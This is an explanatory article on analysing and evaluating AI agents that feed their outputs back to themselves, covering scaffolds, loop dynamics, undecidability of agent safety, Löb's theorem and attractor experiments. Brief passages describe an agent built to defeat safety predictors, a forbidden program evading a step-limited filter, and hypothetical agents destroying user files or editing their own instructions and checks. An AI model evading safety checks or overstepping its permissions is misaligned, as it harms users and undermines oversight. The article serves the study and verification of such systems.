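# Evaluating AI systems that act on their own outputs: loops, self-critique and hierarchies

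## What is a system that works on its own outputs?

A system works on its own outputs when the result of one step becomes part of the input to the next. In current AI, such a system is usually a language model inside a program that calls it repeatedly. The model writes a draft, the program returns the draft to it, often with new information, and the model writes again. Coding assistants and research assistants run this way. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the cybernetics of the 1940s, which studied how machines adapt through feedback, and to EURISKO, a program of the early 1980s that could modify its own problem-solving rules. With language models, the output passed back is ordinary text, so the same arrangement works for a bug fix, a literature search or a set of instructions to the model itself.

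### From a model to a loop

A language model takes a text and returns a probability for every possible next token. A token is a short chunk of text, often a word or part of one, and averages roughly three quarters of an English word (Kaplanski, 2026, *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*). To produce a reply, software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, do not change during this process, and the model keeps nothing from one call to the next. Any instructions, earlier conversation or file contents it needs must therefore be in the text it receives, called its context. The context window is the maximum length of that text.

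The scaffold, which some sources call the "harness", is the software around the model that builds its prompts, stores its memory, calls tools and determines what happens next. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) includes skill libraries and stopping rules in the scaffold. It counts a model running in a loop with tools and memory as an agent, but not a bare model called once.

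Suppose a developer reports that a date-reading function crashes on an empty string. A coding agent opens the file, drafts a fix and runs the project's tests. Eleven pass and one fails with an error message. The agent reads the message, writes a second draft and runs the tests again. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of agent as its working example, and *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how a commercial one, OpenAI's Codex CLI, works. The Codex scaffold builds a prompt from its instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working directory and the user's request. The model replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as running a shell command. If the model requests a tool, the scaffold runs it, adds the request and the result to the prompt, and calls the model again.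 The loop stops when a reply contains no tool request, which may be after hundreds of tool calls.

A loop, then, is a process in which a system's output becomes part of its next input, and one line is enough to write it down:

state(t+1) = F( state(t), new information, chance )

Here t counts rounds, where a round is one pass through the loop. The state is everything the system carries from one step to the next. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes the full context and any lasting memory in the state. For a coding agent, the state also includes the edited files, because the next test run executes them.

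The new information in the example is the test report. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) also counts execution traces, intermediate changes, rewards and the judgments of automatic checkers as new information. These are all external feedback, which is information about the model's output that comes from outside the model. If the agent only rereads its patch and comments on it, there is no new information and the round is self-critique, which some papers call "intrinsic self-correction". Tests that the agent wrote itself fall in between, because they are actually run but the model decided what results to expect.

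The software samples tokens at random, so two runs from the same state can produce different patches, and their states differ from then on. Tools also add some randomness. For example, a test that needs the network may pass now and fail a minute later.

That leaves F, which has two main parts. The first is the model, which produces an output y(t) from whatever portion of the state the scaffold puts in the context. The second is the update rule, which fixes how the new output and the new information change the state:

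y(t) ~ model( context built from state(t) )

state(t+1) = U( state(t), y(t), new information )

The sign ~ means "drawn at random from". Kaplanski makes the same division, which matters because a developer can change U without changing the model. The division also shows how much depends on the scaffold. If the scaffold cuts a long error message after twenty lines and the line that identifies the error is the twenty-first, the model has to revise without it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that error recovery and coherence over long runs are properties of the scaffold and not of the model. Their equations do imply that no model can use information the scaffold leaves out, but they do not quite support the broader conclusion, since two models can receive the same complete error message and only one may produce the right repair.

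A program can also repeat itself without being a loop in this sense. For example, a script that runs the tests every night and emails the log does the same thing whatever the log contains. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) distinguishes agents from such scripts, and from single model calls, because an agent's later behaviour depends on the results it gets back.

### Append, replace and summarise

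Three update rules cover most systems. Append keeps the old text and adds the new output and any feedback at the end. Replace discards the old text, so state(t+1) is y(t). Summarise swaps the history for a shorter account, which the model itself usually writes.

When the coding agent's first draft fails, the append rule puts the bug report, the failed draft and the error in the next prompt. A strict replace rule keeps only the latest draft, so nothing in the prompt stops the agent from retrying an idea that has already failed. The summarise rule may keep a sentence such as "returning nothing breaks the sorting test", but any error in the summary also becomes part of the state.

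Real agents mix these rules, so the same agent can append for the first hour of a job and summarise afterwards. Codex normally appends, so that each old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. Bolin explains that this saves computation, because the servers can reuse their work on a prefix that has not changed. Once the conversation passes a set number of tokens, Codex replaces the history with a shorter stand-in, which is called compaction. In an early version the stand-in was a written summary. It now includes an encrypted item, so an outside evaluator can no longer read the whole state. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, documents a milder option besides compaction, in which the scaffold drops old tool results that the agent could fetch again but keeps the record of the call. The crudest method is to cut the history, as Kaplanski does in one experimental set-up that keeps only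 the last 12,000 characters.

### Four kinds of self-reference

Papers on these systems use many names that begin with "self", and Chen and colleagues object that the names hide large differences. There are four activities to distinguish.

| What the system does with its output | In the coding agent | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Reads it | The second draft builds on the first, which is still in the prompt | Until the text drops out of the context |
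| Judges it | The model lists faults in its patch, then revises | Usually until the task ends |
| Stores it for later tasks | The agent saves a note on how to run this project's tests | Until someone deletes or overwrites the note |
| Rewrites its own instructions or code with it | The agent edits its system prompt or its test-running tool | Across all later tasks, until someone reverts the edit |

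Any model that writes more than one token continues from its own output, since each token is added to the text used to produce the next. Judging that output adds a separate, deliberate step, as in Self-Refine (2023), a method in which one model drafts, criticises and revises. Storing output keeps it available after a task ends. Reflexion (2023) keeps a model's written reflections on its attempts, and Tayal and colleagues distinguish raw logs of this sort from distilled rules and from reusable skills such as working code.

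Rewriting changes F itself in the equation, so the next round follows a different rule from the last. Ren and colleagues describe an agent as a pair made up of the model's weights and a scaffold, which consists of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. The system also keeps a short-lived working state, separate from the pair, which it typically discards when the task is over. Ordinary rounds change only this working state, whereas an agent that edits its own prompt or control code changes F. Saving a note is a borderline case. It changes the agent, because memory is part of the scaffold in this scheme, but it doesn't change the program that reads the note. Developers can also train a model on its own outputs, which changes the weights. Ren and colleagues describe this as slower and more stable than editing the scaffold.

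The word "self" does not always mean that the feedback comes from the system itself. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) counts a process as self-improvement even when it relies on outside checkers, critics or teacher models, so long as it runs without continuous human supervision. The coding agent with its test suite qualifies under that definition, but it is not doing self-critique in the narrow sense, because the tests supply information that the model did not have.

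### Two kinds of hierarchy

"Hierarchical" also covers two different designs. In one, the levels are modules inside a single neural network that update at different speeds. A fast module might change its internal numbers at every step of a computation, while a slow module changes once every several steps and sets the conditions under which the fast one works. Ren and colleagues describe an early relative, the fast-weight programmer of 1991, in which a slow network learns through ordinary training to set the rapidly changing weights of a second network. The levels in such designs exchange arrays of numbers, which a person cannot read directly.

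The other design is an organisation of agents, in which an orchestrator divides a task among subagents and combines their results. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes one that answers research questions. A lead agent analyses the query, saves its plan to memory in case the context overflows, and creates subagents, each with its own task description and context window. The subagents search in parallel and send back condensed findings. The lead agent then asks for more research or ends the loop and passes everything to another agent, which adds the citations. For the date-reading bug, an orchestrator might have one subagent reproduce the crash and another look for the same mistake elsewhere in the project.

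The orchestrator and its subagents exchange text, so an engineer can log a subagent's message, correct it by hand or replace the subagent with a different model. None of this is straightforward with two modules that learned to work together during training. Each subagent also runs its own loop inside the orchestrator's loop, so the "new information" that reaches the orchestrator is itself a model's output.

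### What a benchmark measures, and what a loop changes

An ordinary benchmark is a list of inputs with a method for scoring the outputs. The tester sends each input to the model, collects one response and reports accuracy, the share of responses that are correct. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes this kind of single-turn test as needing only a prompt, a response and grading logic. The inputs exist before the model runs, and every model tested gets the same ones.

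In a loop, the test set supplies only the first input. Here, that is the bug report and the project's files. The agent's second input also contains its own first patch and the error that patch caused, neither of which the benchmark's author wrote. Changing the model, the wording of the prompt or the update rule changes the later inputs too. Two agents that start on the same task may be working on different problems by the third round, so a high score on the test set's inputs is not direct evidence of how a system will perform on inputs it has yet to write.

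A tester can restore fixed inputs by recording an expert's session and asking the model for the next step at each point. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes such offline tests, which score how well an agent imitates recorded behaviour, from online tests, in which the agent's own actions change the environment's state. Offline tests are easy to repeat, but the coding agent never has to recover from its own bad patch, because the expert's history does not contain that patch.

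Online tests need a few more terms. Anthropic calls each attempt at a task a trial, the complete record of it a transcript, and the final state of the environment the outcome. If an agent ends by saying it has fixed a bug, that message is part of the transcript, while the outcome is whether the function now works. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software problems, a fix passes only if the tests that failed before now pass and the other tests still pass. Grading the outcome also avoids penalising an agent for taking an unusual route. This matters because agents can take quite different valid paths from the same starting point, as Anthropic found with its research system.

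Results vary by chance between trials, so testers often run several. The measure pass@k is the share of tasks that at least one of k attempts solves. If an agent succeeds on 75% of independent trials at some task, it has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three trials and about a 42% chance of succeeding in all three, which Anthropic writes as pass^3. A high pass@k is useful only if somebody can tell which attempt worked. Majority vote, which papers also call self-consistency, avoids that check by sampling several independent answers and taking the most common one. It works better for questions with short answers than for code, where two correct patches may have no lines in common.

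In an ablation, evaluators remove one part of a system, such as the coding agent's critique step, and rerun the test to see what that part contributed. Held-out tasks are tasks that the developers set aside and did not use to build or tune the system, so that a high score does not simply reflect fitting to the test. If an agent has a memory, a task also stops being held out once the agent has saved notes from it.

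## Can the behaviour of a loop be worked out without running it?

An engineer who knows the model and the update rule, and who fixes the randomness, can calculate each state of a loop from the one before, but may still have to go through every step to find out where the loop ends up. Three areas of theory are relevant: computability, the study of systems that amplify small errors, and the logic of systems that prove things about themselves. All three establish limits, but people often read more into them than the theorems support.

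### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. This task is called the halting problem. The proof is by contradiction. If such a decider, H, existed, a programmer could write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program stops when given its own text. D would then run forever if H outputs "stops", and stop if H outputs "runs forever". When D is given its own text, H's output about D is therefore wrong in either case, so H cannot exist.

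Turing proved that no single method can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will stop. This doesn't rule out working out the answer for most everyday programs. For example, a program that counts to ten will clearly stop.

Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1951. By Rice's theorem, no general method can decide any non-trivial question about what programs compute, where "non-trivial" means that some programs have the property and others lack it. For example, no method can tell, for every function a coding agent might write, whether it returns the right date for every string. The theorem covers only what programs compute, so a text search can still check whether a function contains the word "return".

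### A model in a loop as a general computer

Both theorems concern Turing machines, idealised computers with a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape for memory. A language model called once is much weaker. Dale Schuurmans pointed out in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2023) that a deterministic model reading a text of limited length is only a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of possible states. He connected a Google model, Flan-U-PaLM 540B, to an external memory and had it simulate a universal Turing machine, which can carry out any computation that any computer can, given enough time and memory, but ordinary software parsed the model's replies and managed the memory.

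Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, removed the parsers. Their external process treats the text as a queue. At each step it gives the model a fixed table of rules and the next two symbols in the queue. The model writes one or two symbols, the process adds them to the end of the queue, and the reading window moves along by one. The table has 2,027 rules over 262 symbols, derived from a known universal machine with 15 states and two tape symbols. The researchers tested Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001 on all 2,027 rules with the randomness switched off, and it gave the right output every time. Each step uses only one rule, so a model that applies every rule correctly can run any program this way.

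Only 16 of the rules write two symbols, but the result depends on them because no other rules make the queue longer. Without them the queue keeps its original length, and the loop is no more powerful than a linear bounded automaton, a machine that can use only the space its input takes up and so is not universal.

The result shows little about how capable the model is. Schuurmans and colleagues prove that a 4-gram model, which picks each symbol from the previous three, would also be enough. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about universality in general, since most programming languages have it. The construction is also very slow. Moving the simulated machine one place to the right along its tape takes n(n−1)² + 3n model calls when the queue holds n symbols, which is 980,400 calls for a queue of 100.

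A 2021 proof showed that the transformer, the network design behind most language models, can simulate any Turing machine. In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) object that most such proofs build a different transformer for each maximum input length. They prove that one fixed transformer with finite numerical precision cannot do arithmetic on expressions of every length. In very long texts, its codes for word position begin to repeat, and the weights it gives to some tokens round to zero. But an agent built from such transformers, with a memory, simple tools and a loop, can simulate any Turing machine. The Gemini result is consistent with this, because the model never has to read more than the rule table and two symbols at a time.

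### What undecidability rules out

In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) apply the theorems to agents that run programs as tools. They construct an agent that runs a harmless program p on its input and, if p stops, runs a forbidden program q. This agent is unsafe on an input exactly when p stops on that input, so a method that predicted its safety for every input would solve the halting problem. They also show that any proposed safety predictor is wrong about some agent. That agent runs the predictor on its own description and does the opposite of what was predicted, as D does in Turing's proof.

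Nobody would deploy these agents, which exist only to defeat prediction. A developer usually wants to know about one particular agent. The undecidability of the halting problem rules out a method that is always right about every agent, but it does not prevent a developer from estimating that one agent, on tasks like last month's, deletes the wrong file in about two runs out of a thousand. *SoK* (2025), a paper on the permissions that agents receive, overlooks this difference when it concludes from the halting problem that nobody can quantify an agent's risk in advance.

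Real agents also have limits on memory and time. If the context has a maximum length, every stored value has a maximum size and every tool has a timeout, there are only finitely many possible contexts. A deterministic run must then either stop or return to an earlier context, after which it repeats itself. Sampling does not change this argument much, because an analyst can treat the random choices as extra input. Franco and Gershenson conclude that simulation can determine whether such an agent is safe, provided that the list of forbidden programs is checkable. Their example becomes trivial under these limits, because with a timeout p always returns something and the agent always goes on to run q.

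Even the bounded problem has been proved PSPACE-complete in general. This places it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and nobody knows a method for such problems that is fast in every case. A window of 1,000 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 can hold 10^5000 different texts, so the guarantee that a run eventually repeats is of no practical use. Bounding the problem can also change what the analyst is checking. For example, if a filter blocks every program that behaves like q within the first thousand steps, a copy of q that wastes a thousand steps before starting will pass.

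Narrower questions can often be answered. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched 6,549 software projects that use language-model agents for loops with no effective stopping limit, without running any of the projects. Their program, IAL-Scan, extracts the loops, model calls, tool calls, changes of state and limits from the source code. It joins them into a graph and searches for paths that can repeat a costly action, or keep enlarging the state, with no limit covering the whole path. It reported 74 cases, and manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. In one project, a function called the model repeatedly, adding each web search request to the message history, and stopped only when the model replied without requesting a search.

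Rice's theorem does not rule out this kind of check, because IAL-Scan looks for a suitable limit in the code and does not predict what the agent will do. It therefore cannot detect an agent that stays within its limits but makes no progress. Of the 74 cases, 68 were confirmed, but this does not show how many faulty loops it missed. Developers can ensure that a loop ends, whatever the model writes, by capping it at 50 rounds and setting a timeout on every model and tool call. These limits do not guarantee that the files will be in good condition at round 50.

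### Small errors and long forecasts

An exact answer may be more than a developer needs. A cheaper plan is to build an approximate predictor of one step and apply it repeatedly. Whether this works depends on what the loop does to small errors, and a rule with a single number as its state is enough to show both possibilities. The rule, known as the logistic map, replaces x with

r · x · (1 − x)

where x lies between 0 and 1 and r is a constant.

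With r = 3.2 and a starting value of x = 0.4, the first step gives 3.2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.768. The second gives 3.2 × 0.768 × 0.232, or about 0.570, and the next three values are 0.784, 0.541 and 0.795. By the tenth step the sequence alternates between about 0.513 and 0.799, and almost every other starting value leads to the same cycle. Near the cycle, an error shrinks to about 16% of its size every two steps. A forecaster who is slightly wrong at step 5 will therefore be almost exactly right at step 15, though a larger early error could lead them to confuse which of the two values comes next.

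With r = 3.9, the same formula behaves very differently. Suppose the true value is 0.500, and a one-step predictor gives 0.501 but applies the formula perfectly from then on.

| Steps after the error | True value | Forecast | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.975 | 0.975 | 0.000004 |
| 5 | 0.443 | 0.442 | 0.0002 |
| 10 | 0.104 | 0.103 | 0.0005 |
| 15 | 0.412 | 0.392 | 0.02 |
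| 18 | 0.632 | 0.741 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.328 | 0.735 | 0.41 |

The gap almost vanishes at first, because the curve is flat at 0.5. The forecast looks excellent for ten steps but is useless by step 20. After the first step, the gap grows by a factor of about 1.8 per step on average, so making it ten times smaller at that point would add only four or five good steps. The calculation involves nothing random or hidden, yet a test of the predictor's accuracy over one step, or even ten, would not have revealed the problem.

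A text loop is only analogous to this. The gap between 0.500 and 0.501 has a definite size, but there is no agreed measure of distance between two drafts. Deleting "not" from an instruction can have a much larger effect than rewording a whole paragraph. Because outputs are sampled, two runs of a text loop can diverge even from identical starting text. New information can also bring runs back together, as when a failing test leads to the same repair in two different drafts. Experiments have found that some text loops settle into stable patterns and others do not, so a developer cannot assume that errors will grow or that they will fade.

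Theory does not settle the matter for language models either. Qiao and colleagues prove that changing one earlier token in a text of n tokens can shift a fixed transformer's output scores by at most a constant times (ln n)^(L−1)/n, where L is the number of layers. This bound approaches zero as the text grows, which suggests that a single change has less effect in a longer text. At practical lengths, however, the bound is too large to be useful. With 60 layers and 100,000 tokens, the expression exceeds 10^57 even before including the constant. Even a very small shift in the scores can also change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, after which the continuations differ.

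### Proof before change

A system that rewrites its own code is harder to analyse, because the rule F that an analyst has studied may no longer be the rule in use. One response, which Jürgen Schmidhuber set out in *Gödel Machines* (2003), is to allow a rewrite only after a proof that it helps. According to his retrospective *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007), the machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its initial software and what its designers know of the environment, together with a formal measure of success called a utility function. A proof searcher, which is part of the same software, tests candidate rewrites paired with possible proofs that they will increase utility. When it finds a valid pair, the machine carries out the rewrite, even if this replaces the proof searcher.

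Schmidhuber argues that such a rewrite is globally optimal, not just a local improvement, because the machine must first prove that switching now is better than continuing to search, even allowing for the chance of finding something better later. This optimality is relative to the machine's axioms and what can be proved from them, so the machine never makes a useful change if no proof is available.

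That restriction is severe for the systems in use today. Suppose the coding agent could switch from running its tests after every edit to running them after every third edit. To prove that the change helps, it would need axioms about which bugs people will report and how its language model will respond to them, and nobody has such axioms.

### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

Even if the axioms were available, a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 would pose a further obstacle. Let T be a formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules of proof, that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and let S be any statement. By Löb's theorem, if T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", then T proves S. The system can therefore prove that its proofs of a statement would be reliable only when it can already prove the statement. For example, a consistent system cannot prove that 0 =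 1 would be true if the system proved it, because the system would then prove that 0 = 1.

We assume that T proves "if T proves S, then S". We then use Gödel's methods to construct a sentence L equivalent to "if T proves L, then S".

1. Suppose T proves L. Then T also proves that it has a proof of L, since checking a proof is routine arithmetic. Putting this together with the content of L, T proves S.
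2. T can carry out the reasoning in step 1 itself, so T proves "if T proves L, then T proves S".
3. By the starting assumption, T can go from "T proves S" to S. So T proves "if T proves L, then S", which is equivalent to L.
4. T has now proved L. It can check that proof, apply L once more and conclude S.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked out what this means for self-modifying systems in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). "Tiling" is a repeating pattern in which an agent approves a very similar agent, which approves another in turn. Suppose a parent agent acts only after proving in T that the action is safe, and is considering whether to hand over to a faster successor that follows the same rule. The parent cannot check all the successor's future actions in advance, so it needs a general argument: the successor will act only on proofs in T, whatever T proves safe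 is safe, and therefore the successor's actions will be safe. Löb's theorem restricts the middle step, which T can establish only for actions it can already prove safe one by one. The parent therefore cannot approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does, at least by this argument, even though nothing is wrong with the successor.

Some methods partly avoid the obstacle. The parent can use stronger axioms than the successor, including an axiom that the successor's system proves only true statements. This works for one handover, but each generation's axioms are weaker than the last, so the designer must give the first agent axioms strong enough for the whole chain. The designer can instead keep the original checker permanently and require a separate proof for each action or change. Löb's theorem does not rule out these individual proofs, but the checker never improves, and it rejects safe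 changes that nobody can prove safe. The obstacle remains for agents with limited computing power, because a version of Löb's theorem also applies to systems with bounded memory and proof length.

The third option gives up certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Such an agent can be 99% confident in its successor's conclusions without proving them correct. Armstrong did not show that these agents would preserve their properties from one generation to the next. Demski and colleagues sketch basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility and use versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before receiving its evidence.

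A language-model agent can still edit its own prompt today, because it does not derive its actions from axioms. Löb's theorem limits how much assurance a proof could give, even for an idealised reasoner with a complete description of itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a recent system that rewrites its own code, uses tests instead of a proof.

### What runs can establish

A tester can run the loop on a sample of tasks and count the failures without a theory of how the model works. If 300 independent runs contain no failures, the tester can be about 95% confident that the failure rate on such tasks is below 1%, since a loop with a 1% failure rate would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time. A single failed run proves that the loop can fail, but successful runs can't prove that it never will. The theory has the same asymmetry. For the agent that runs p and then q, a program can list the unsafe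 inputs by trying all inputs in parallel and recording each one on which the agent requests q, but Franco and Gershenson prove that no program can list the safe ones.

Exhaustive testing is impractical for all but the shortest loops. If each step has b possible continuations, there are b^T different runs of length T. Ten continuations over 20 steps give 10^20 runs, which would take about three million years to complete at a million runs a second. Different runs sometimes lead to the same state, and a tester who can recognise this has fewer cases to check. This helps most when the update rule keeps the state small, and least when it appends everything.

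Sampling avoids the count by drawing runs in proportion to how likely they are, so it covers common behaviour well and rare behaviour badly. Suppose a coding agent destroys a user's files in one run out of 10,000. A test of 300 runs has about a 3% chance of revealing this, while 100,000 runs in real use would produce about ten such losses. Testers can improve their odds of finding rare failures by starting some runs from chosen states, for example with a wrong patch or a misleading note already in the history.

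## What happens when a model's text is fed back to it many times?

Researchers have run loops for dozens of rounds on tasks with no right or wrong answer, such as rewording a sentence, polishing an abstract or keeping a conversation going. These experiments show what a text becomes under a given model and update rule when nothing outside the loop corrects it. Most of the loops settle into a recognisable pattern, which depends heavily on the instruction. The amount of earlier text the scaffold keeps affects how easily a later disturbance can shift them.

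### Fixed points, cycles and drift

A text is a fixed point of a loop if the next round returns it unchanged. In a two-step cycle, the loop alternates between two texts, as the logistic map alternates between two values at r = 3.2. Drift is gradual movement away from the starting text, which can add up to a large change even if each round changes little. An attractor is a text, cycle or kind of text that a loop settles into and returns to after small disturbances. Establishing an attractor therefore requires disturbing the loop to see whether it returns, as well as watching it stay in one place.

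Sampling makes exact repetition less likely, so researchers usually ask whether two texts are close. The simplest measure is edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text. This measure ignores meaning. Changing "The function is safe" to "The function is unsafe" takes two insertions, which gives a distance of 2/22, or about 0.09, while a faithful paraphrase can score above 0.6.

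To compare meanings, researchers use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a text, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Each list can be treated as an arrow in a space with many dimensions, and the usual similarity between two texts is the cosine of the angle between their arrows u and v:

(u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine similarity of two texts is 1 when their embedding vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Researchers embed the output of every round and compare it with the previous output to see whether the loop is still moving, and with the starting text to see how far it has drifted. A clustering program then groups nearby outputs, and a loop that stays in one group for many rounds counts as settled.

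The result depends on how the researcher defines a cluster. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, requires consecutive outputs in a cluster to have a similarity of at least 0.8 and every output to lie within a chosen radius of the cluster's centre, but allows up to two violations in a row. Kaplanski sets four checks and calls a loop "attractor-like" if it passes three. The first requires the state just before the end to predict the final cluster with at least 70% accuracy. The second requires the loop to revisit or stay in the same regions clearly more often than a baseline such as the same outputs in shuffled order. The third requires the amount of revisiting to fall in the same broad band under at least two of three embedding models. The fourth requires runs to draw together, return to regions they have left, or collapse into a narrow range of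 outputs.

### Polishing and paraphrasing

The clearest fixed points come from *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), in which GPT-5.5 polished the abstracts of 50 machine-learning papers from 2025 ten times each. Each polished abstract replaced the previous version in the prompt, while the paper's title stayed there throughout. The researchers ran the loop at the default temperature and again at temperature 0, which removes nearly all the randomness in choosing tokens.

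They treated an abstract as settled once two consecutive rounds each had an edit distance below 0.02 and changed the word count by less than 3%. All 50 abstracts settled at both temperatures. At the default temperature, the average edit distance between one version and the next closely followed the curve

Δ(t) ≈ 0.0585 · e^(−0.923t) + 0.0070

where t is 0 for the first round. The curve gives about 0.066 for the first round, 0.030 for the second and 0.016 for the third. The part above the floor of 0.007 shrinks to about 40% of its size each round, and the floor itself represents small changes that never quite stop.

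A text that comes back unchanged in one round can still change in a later one. At the default temperature, 94% of the 50 abstracts came back unchanged in at least one round, but only 56% did in the last, so at least 19 changed again after an unchanged round. Even at temperature 0, where every abstract had an unchanged round, four changed in the last one.

The prompt also made fixed points likely, because it told the model to leave a sentence alone if it was already optimal and to avoid unnecessary paraphrasing. A paraphrasing prompt makes them less likely, because returning the text unchanged would disobey it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences for 15 rounds and found that the models tended to alternate between two versions of a sentence. In one example, GPT-4o-mini wrote that the filibuster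 "serves as a safeguard to prevent" majority domination, changed this to "acts as a protection to stop" in the next round, and returned to the "safeguard" wording in the round after that.

Wang and colleagues scored the alternation with the formula

τ = 1 − average of d(T(i), T(i−2))

where T(i) is the text after round i and d is edit distance. A perfect two-step cycle scores 1. Llama3-70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81, GPT-4o-mini 0.83 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86. A text that had stopped changing altogether would also score 1, so τ alone can't distinguish a cycle from a fixed point. The better evidence is the full grid of distances between rounds, in which even-numbered texts resemble each other, odd-numbered texts resemble each other, and the two groups differ.

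Wang and colleagues argue that the cycles occur because paraphrasing is reversible. If B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is also a good paraphrase of B. They found that predicting the earlier text from the later one was hard at first, but after several rounds it was about as easy as predicting the later text from the earlier one. When they also showed the model the previous paraphrase and required the new text to differ from both, the loop moved to a three-step cycle. This fits their explanation, because the nearest familiar text the model could still use was then three rounds back.

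Most attempts to break the two-step cycle only weakened it. It persisted when the researchers switched at random among four prompts, alternated among four models, or raised the temperature from 0.6 to 1.5. A prompt that asked for varied vocabulary and sentence structure lowered τ from 0.80 to 0.67 for GPT-4o-mini. When the researchers altered 5% of the text after each round, swapping in synonyms lowered τ only slightly, from 0.77 to 0.73, while changing the order of words lowered it to 0.62.

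The set-up favoured repetition because, in each round, the software generated ten paraphrases and passed on the most probable. When Wang and colleagues passed on a randomly chosen paraphrase instead, the cycle weakened and the text lost little meaning. Most scaffolds sample one reply and use it, so they may cycle less than these scores suggest.

Wang and colleagues also found two-step patterns in polishing, with a τ of 0.86, whereas Wu and colleagues found texts that almost stopped changing. One study only asked the model to polish the text, while the other discouraged needless edits. The studies also used models from different generations, and nobody has yet varied the prompt or the model generation while holding the other fixed. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026), a study of programs that a model rewrites repeatedly, cites similar convergence when models repeatedly refactor code (reorganise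 it without changing what it does). It also cites work on chains of translation, where distortion accumulates as the chain gets longer.

### Negation, and what a clustering rule can miss

Tacheny compared two instructions using the same small model, deepseek-r1:8b, and the same opening sentence: "Music has the power to connect people across cultures and generations." One instruction was to make the sentence slightly more fluent while keeping its exact meaning. The other was to summarise the sentence and then negate its main idea. Tacheny ran each loop once, for 50 rounds, under the replace rule.

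In the rewriting loop, similarity between consecutive outputs stayed between 0.82 and 0.95, and similarity to the opening sentence levelled off at about 0.75. Tacheny classes this as contraction towards an attractor. There were five clusters at a radius of 0.1, two at 0.2 and one at 0.3. Tacheny treats these as views of the same convergence at different resolutions, which is reasonable for one smooth run, but a statement such as "the loop has two attractors" is then meaningless without the radius. Unlike GPT-5.5 with its abstracts, the model never settled on fixed wording and was still producing a new sentence every round at the end.

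In the negation loop, similarity between consecutive outputs was mostly between 0.2 and 0.6, and similarity to the opening sentence was mostly below 0.2. The program found no clusters at any radius, so Tacheny classes the loop as exploratory, meaning it keeps moving without settling. But the outputs seem more orderly than that. By round 35 the model was writing that reality is an objective truth independent of human perception, in round 36 that it is a subjective interpretation, and in round 37 that it is fixed and objective again. For most of the second half of the run, the model argued both sides of whether reality is objective or ordered.

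Tacheny's clustering rule could not have detected this pattern, because it requires each output to resemble the one before it, and every consecutive pair fails that test in a loop that alternates between opposites. Comparing each output with the one two rounds earlier, as Wang and colleagues did, would be a better test. Kaplanski used a similar summarise-and-negate instruction with gpt-4o-mini and labels the loop "absorbing", meaning it collapses into a narrow range of outputs. The different models may explain some of the disagreement, but the disagreement also shows that a label such as "exploratory" means little without the method used to assign it.

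### Two copies of one model in conversation

Two copies of a model in conversation form a loop under the append rule. Anthropic describes such experiments in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which reports tests of the model. It connected two copies with minimal instructions, for example that they had complete freedom, and analysed 200 conversations of 30 turns each.

In 90–100% of conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other, and by turn 30 most conversations had turned to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or near-empty messages. The word "consciousness" appeared in every transcript, about 96 times on average, and one transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and reported that it had not trained the model to behave this way.

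Two other observations help determine whether this state should be called an "attractor". In automated tests that gave the model a specific task or role, it still entered the state within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions, so the open-ended prompt was not the only cause. But when the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, before the spiritual phase began. The end state therefore depended partly on a scaffold that kept prompting the copies for replies after both had finished.

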